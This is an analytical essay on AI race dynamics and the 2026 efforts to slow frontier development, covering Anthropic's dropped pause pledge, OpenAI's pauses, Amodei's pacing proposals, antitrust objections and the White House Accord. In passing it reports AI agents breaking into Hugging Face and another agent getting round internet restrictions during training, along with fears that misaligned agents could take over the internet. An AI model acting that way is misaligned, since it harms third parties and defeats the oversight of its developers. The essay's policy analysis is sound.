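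Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can develop a capability in private and reveal it only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes a slow pace harder to sustain. AI laboratories use models internally before they release them, so an agreement that covered only released products would leave that delay in place.

Knowing a rival's position helps builders that are trying to stop, because it lets them detect cheating, but it is dangerous when builders are determined to race. *Racing to the Precipice* models the second case. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the teams learn how skilled they both are, because a team that knows its rival is close behind takes more risks. These teams choose their level of safety once and cannot make a deal, so the result does not cover builders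 that are trying to stop. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of an agreement.

### Losing staff or permits

Distrust can slow a builder without any agreement to pause, if engineers leave or a council refuses permission for a data centre. It rarely slows all builders equally. A laboratory that recruits people by promising to be careful has more to lose by being careless than one that never made that promise, and if its engineers leave for a rival, the rival speeds up.

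Suppose such losses cut A's chance of winning from 70% to 50% in the first example. The risk of continuing the race rises from 16% to 20%, because the reckless builder is now more likely to win. The r needed to justify A's stopping falls from 56% to 40%, because A has a smaller advantage to give up. People who punish only the more careful builder therefore strengthen the case for a pause, but they make the outcome worse if no pause follows. A may also be no more willing to stop, because Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest when competitors are almost level and cutting safety slightly can decide who wins.

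Permit refusals affect builders more evenly than resignations do. A state that refused all new data centres would slow every company that wanted to build there, whatever its reputation. But companies could build in another state or abroad, and a foreign rival would lose nothing. Nobody seems to have documented a builder losing a permit because people thought it careless about superintelligence.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

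Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is the clearest case of a builder acting on the rival argument. An early version of its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pledge.

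Anthropic's new policy gives the rival argument as the reason. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. In the formula's terms, Anthropic was claiming that b is well above a and that r is low. Karnofsky is explicit about r, saying he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by one laboratory as an opportunity, though he doesn't name them.

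Anthropic (2026) gives other reasons too. The company's thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to prove that the risk was high. Politicians had become less interested in safety rules, and no single company could provide some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. A RAND report on protecting models from the most capable state hackers had judged the highest level of security "currently not possible".

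Karnofsky adds that the pledge distorted the company's judgement. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down, so they felt enormous pressure to find that it had not. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but a pledge that penalises a company for admitting danger gives it a reason to underestimate that danger.

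Anthropic's new policy still promises to delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could do or greatly speed up the work of a large research team, in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can show their models are safe, it will delay until it matches them. The company admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments about competitors.

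These conditions mostly follow from the formula. A builder with a long lead can wait without losing the race to B, and a builder whose rivals are all careful gains nothing by beating them. But Anthropic no longer promises to delay when the danger is high, its rivals are close and not all of them are careful, which is the case most people had in mind when they read the original pledge. Whatever its rivals do, it still promises to maintain its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, publish a list of safety goals, and report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for continuing.

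Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's pledge always had an escape clause. The 2023 version let the company loosen its safeguards in an extreme emergency, and the next version let it do so if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

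Critics reply that hardly anybody understood the pledge that way. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one person says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another says people made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answers that there is probably some truth in this, but that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. The comments come from critics who follow Anthropic closely, so they are poor evidence of how many employees felt misled.

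A more basic criticism concerns r. Karnofsky treats the rivals' response as something Anthropic has to accept, while his critics think Anthropic could change it. One commenter wanted Amodei to say publicly that a pause was possible and desirable, since political will depends partly on what the leading developers tell people. Williams and Freund similarly think a pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious and could have prompted others to act, while a report that admits the danger and justifies going ahead would not. They also worry that other companies will now weaken their own promises.

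Karnofsky replies that a pause works as a warning only if the evidence is convincing, and that for a long time the evidence will be too ambiguous. He argues that other people would think Anthropic was raising a false alarm, and it would lose credibility. He doesn't rule out a future pause to raise the alarm, but he doesn't want the company to commit to one in advance. This is a reasonable objection to pausing on the evidence of February 2026, but a weaker reason to give up the pledge, because the policy could have kept it for cases in which the evidence was clear.

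Anthropic's estimate of the gap between itself and its rivals also deserves suspicion, because believing it is the safest builder gives the company a reason to do what its investors want. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a forum post from October 2025, suggests that some people in the field are really after status and have persuaded themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they would do it most safely. On LessWrong, one commenter complained that the discussion ignored the money that Amodei and, through marriage, Karnofsky stood to make when Anthropic listed its shares. A financial interest does not make the argument wrong, but outsiders cannot check the figures for a and b, and the people supplying them benefit if the gap is wide.

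Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it, because they thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. Their reasoning is persuasive about Anthropic, but it also means that the company had already put the rival argument ahead of its pledge before anyone rewrote it. A low r can also rise. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the heads of several rival laboratories said within days that they agreed, although agreeing with a slowdown is easier than stopping.

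## What happened when leading developers asked for a slowdown in 2026?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, partly because it thought less careful rivals would carry on. By September its chief executive was asking those rivals to join it in slowing down. The two positions are consistent, because the concern about rivals was a reason not to stop alone. But a joint slowdown needed the consent of competitors, antitrust officials and President Trump, and Anthropic persuaded only the competitors.

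### The July letter

The first public request came mostly from employees. On 28 July, shortly after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, staff at several companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By early August it had 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, according to Willison (2026). Dario Amodei also signed.

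The signatories did not ask anybody to slow down at once. They wanted the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if this ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported for Fortune. People who thought a slowdown premature could therefore sign alongside people who thought it overdue, and the number of names does not show how many wanted one. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, according to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. (thezvi is Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and thinks the laboratories are far too careless.)

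Sam Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. On that account, a laboratory that slowed down alone would be worse off.

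### Pauses by one company at a time

OpenAI slowed down on its own, at least briefly. After the July break-in it paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results), slowed other development and stopped work on its next Astra model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause in training models for release lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned run resumed on 28 August. In September, after another agent got round its internet restrictions during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would end the pause once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, according to its *Improving our alignment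 and security efforts* (2026).

These pauses count against the strongest version of the rival argument, since two leading companies stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else. But both companies had just lost control of their own agents, which gives a company legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem. Each company also decided for itself what to stop and when it was safe to restart. OpenAI's first pause lasted as long as the company had said it would. Its second had no end date, and outsiders could not check whether the company was "confident" enough to resume.

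### Amodei's three steps

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, in a post that drew 172 million views, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers had to slow the rate at which they improved their models because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His other reason was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents would try to do. He feared that such a group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

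Amodei thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. That year's models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently by themselves, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Any case for a pause depends on this claim, though the company he heads had declined in February to promise one.

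He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders would confirm they had done so. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

- Each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators would examine how the company trained its models as well as the finished products, and would report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
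- Leading companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He said some of this would be legally difficult and would need the government's support.
- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

The first step is meant to let rivals trust a later agreement, much as inspections in an earlier example made a rival more likely to keep its word. Only the second step would slow development, and Anthropic could not take it alone.

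Chinese companies would join only at the last step. Before then, Amodei wanted tighter controls on the chips China can buy, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. His plan therefore added a slowdown to the entente strategy, asking China to take part after the United States had secured its lead.

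The three steps also do little about open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after publication. Willison notes that in July Amodei had not signed an open letter defending such models, and had warned about their misuse while denying that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban.

### Rivals agree, governments refuse

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed "variations" of the proposal within hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety concerns. All four could say that they took safety seriously, but only Altman made a new commitment, promising that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators.

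Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The contest is with China, so in Trump's view an American slowdown would give China a chance to win. Altman replied that the president could still win the Nobel Peace Prize. Beijing was not receptive either. Alberto quotes Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and to exclude China from governing AI. Amodei had hoped that keeping America's lead over China would reassure Americans, but it also gave China a reason to reject the plan.

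### The request for an antitrust exemption

Competitors who agree to slow down their products may be breaking the law. Holland & Knight explains that courts could treat a pacing agreement as a conspiracy to restrict output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and that the exemption for joint research gives only partial protection. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations.

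A few days later, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He said they wanted barriers against new competitors, although he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Cohere is in a democratic country and builds its own models, so it might have taken part in Amodei's second step, but Gomez expected the largest American companies to design it.

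Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, did not think the companies needed a waiver to talk about safety, which OpenAI had been doing with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Antitrust experts agreed that the law already allows competitors to share some information, for instance on cybersecurity. But a joint slowdown would require competitors to agree to limit development, for example by not training a larger model before June, and antitrust law is meant to prevent that kind of agreement.

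By early October the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, and the administration had dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Law360). Critics on the left took the same view. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed a different way to organise the safety talks. Lawmakers raised similar doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The companies do not appear to have received an exemption.

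### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider assess it, and send the reports to a committee of its board.

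None of these commitments concerns speed. The signatories agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This is much closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Amodei's, and Zuckerberg praised the accord as a significant step.

The accord adopted the idea of outside evaluators in a weaker form. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or standard method of testing, so each company can choose and pay its own examiner. The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). In June the president had ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine the most advanced models before release. Crowell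 & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reads the accord as a move away from that approach and towards companies policing themselves.

The signatories met officials from Trump's Super Intelligence Force on 3 December and accepted some deadlines. They are to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but there is no penalty for missing them.

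### From the accord to December

In October somebody leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to a few congressional offices. The draft would have overridden some state laws on AI safety. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, said it would also have stopped the government from blocking a dangerous model unless the model threatened imminent catastrophic harm. The draft did not limit the speed of AI development. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the company had meant to put its existing proposals into legal language, and that the ideas in Amodei's essay were too new for that. He promised to narrow the part on state laws.

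The Democrats' victory in November improved the prospects of Sanders and Casar's bill, but the new Congress does not meet until January, and the president can veto its bills unless two-thirds of each house vote to override the veto. Alexandr Wang did not ask for a halt when he issued a warning later that month.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned from agreements between companies to legislation. He proposed that developers assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, that government agencies or licensed testers examine it, and that the government have the power to block it. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build a more advanced one, and would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Federal law would set minimum requirements, which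 states could exceed. He also disclosed that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be safe. thezvi challenges the first reason in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If China and everyone else joined a pause, fear of authoritarian states would no longer be a reason to refuse, so Amodei should say whether he would then want one. If he would not, authoritarian rivals were never his main reason for rejecting a pause.

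The steps of 2026 put very different demands on the companies.

| Step | Who would slow down | Who would check | Who was outside it | What was binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Every leading developer, if it became necessary | Not settled | Nobody in principle | Nothing |
| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI | OpenAI | Everyone else | Its own word |
| Embedded evaluators | Nobody | Outside evaluators | Companies that did not volunteer | Public promises by Anthropic and OpenAI |
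| Coordination among democracies | American and allied companies | Outside evaluators | Chinese companies, and in practice smaller firms | Nothing, since no agreement followed |
| Global coordination | American and Chinese companies | Not settled | Nobody in principle | Nothing |
| White House Accord | Nobody | An internal team, a hired auditor and a board committee | Chinese companies and American firms that did not sign | Nothing in law |
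| Amodei's November principles | Companies covered by the law | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Chinese companies | Nothing unless Congress acts |

### Were the builders acting responsibly?

Amodei's explanation is that Anthropic improves the whole industry by setting an example, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. thezvi suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Events after the September essay partly support Amodei. Within days OpenAI copied the promise on evaluators, and within three weeks the accord asked all six signatories for an outside assessor.

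The promise became weaker as it was copied and put into effect. According to thezvi, the laboratories have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access an employee has, because they have trade secrets to protect and supervising outsiders is expensive. Those reasons are understandable, but the promise was valuable because it would let outsiders see what a company would prefer to hide. The six-week delay is also hard to judge, because nobody outside Anthropic knows when the company would otherwise have begun training or whether other work filled the gap.

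The researchers who worry most about AI thought the November proposals were too mild. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, called the 60- to 90-day wait "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that regulators do not know how to predict a model's dangers case by case, so companies could continue dangerously with official approval. Bullock liked the essay but said Anthropic had so far used its influence for one federal bill, which did none of what the essay recommends. As a test, he proposed that somebody write the bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities, so that test may come in the next Congress.

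### Were they protecting their position?

*Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, gives the clearest version of the suspicious reading. A company that accepts a burden and then persuades the state to impose it on everyone gains an advantage if its rivals find it harder to bear. The article borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists" for rules that suit both moralists and profiteers, as laws against selling alcohol suited preachers and smugglers, and says that here one man plays both parts. A slowdown also tends to preserve the order the companies are in when it starts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but observes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares.

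Two conservative publications add that the evaluators are not independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that METR receives money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years as an evaluator. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) goes further and treats the whole field of AI safety as Amodei's creation. The Accenture contract seems the more serious problem, because METR says it takes no money from AI companies, while Accenture has an obvious reason not to upset a company that pays it $1 billion. But paid auditors usually have this weakness, and it would make the evaluators too gentle with Anthropic without necessarily making them harsh towards its rivals.

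If Anthropic mainly wanted to burden its rivals, we would expect it to have lobbied for strict rules that only a rich company could afford. Its October draft was mild, which looks more like an attempt to avoid constraints on itself. The rules OpenAI backs don't fit the cartel theory well either. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, amuseonx reports that OpenAI's lobbyists support provisions of the Frontier Act, which would require continuing assessment by licensed outsiders only for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. amuseonx is hostile to incumbents but admits that a start-up would not face this requirement, and objects instead that there would be too few licensed assessors, so a growing company could run out of money while waiting for one.

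The request for a broad antitrust exemption best fits the suspicious reading, but it also fits the innocent one, because competitors who sincerely wanted to slow down together would need the same exemption. The motive therefore can't be inferred from the request. It would be evidence of sincerity if Anthropic fell behind and kept asking everyone to slow down, since a slowdown would then keep it behind.

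### Was the government the obstacle?

Alberto describes an industry that was afraid and governments that were not. Events since September largely support this. The second of Amodei's three steps needed government help, but within weeks Trump rejected a slowdown and his officials rejected the exemption. So even a sincere agreement among all the leading companies would have exposed them to prosecution.

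The administration does accept some limits, though. Its June controls on Anthropic's newest models were stricter than anything in the accord. Officials were willing to restrict a particular product that alarmed them but not to slow the American industry as a whole. Ferguson's objection also has merit, whatever one thinks of the danger, because the largest companies could abuse an exemption that let them agree on what to build. The government could have addressed the objection by setting the limits itself, which would have needed no exemption, but Trump did not want such limits.

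Government refusal explains the lack of a joint slowdown better than it explains what each company did on its own. The companies did not need permission to delay a model, publish their own waiting periods or give evaluators full access. Anthropic delayed its next training run, but it wrote the October draft itself, and Trump had not forced it to leave out the speed limit.

### Did distrust help or hinder?

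Distrust of the large technology companies made warnings from inside the industry big news and helped politicians who wanted to restrain the companies by law. Sanders could cite the companies' own statements when he told them to "hit the brakes" instead of easing off the accelerator.

Distrust of the developers hindered the kind of slowdown that Amodei had proposed in September. Competitors can set the pace together only if outsiders trust them to hold private talks and to have power over the rest of the industry. Ferguson, Gomez, Hanley and Rao, and Karpf disagree about much else, but all refused that trust. Someone can think Anthropic is a tolerable builder of advanced AI and still not want it to decide how fast everyone else may build.

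Better-liked companies might have failed too. Antitrust officials are wary of any competitors who propose to restrict output together, and Trump refused because he wanted to win the race. He trusted the companies enough to let them police themselves under the accord. The attempt to cooperate on a slowdown failed for several reasons, and no evidence shows how much distrust of the companies contributed.

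A law could let officials block a model whatever its maker intended, without anyone having to trust the laboratories' motives. But people would have to accept rules written by Congress, which most voters did not trust to regulate AI.
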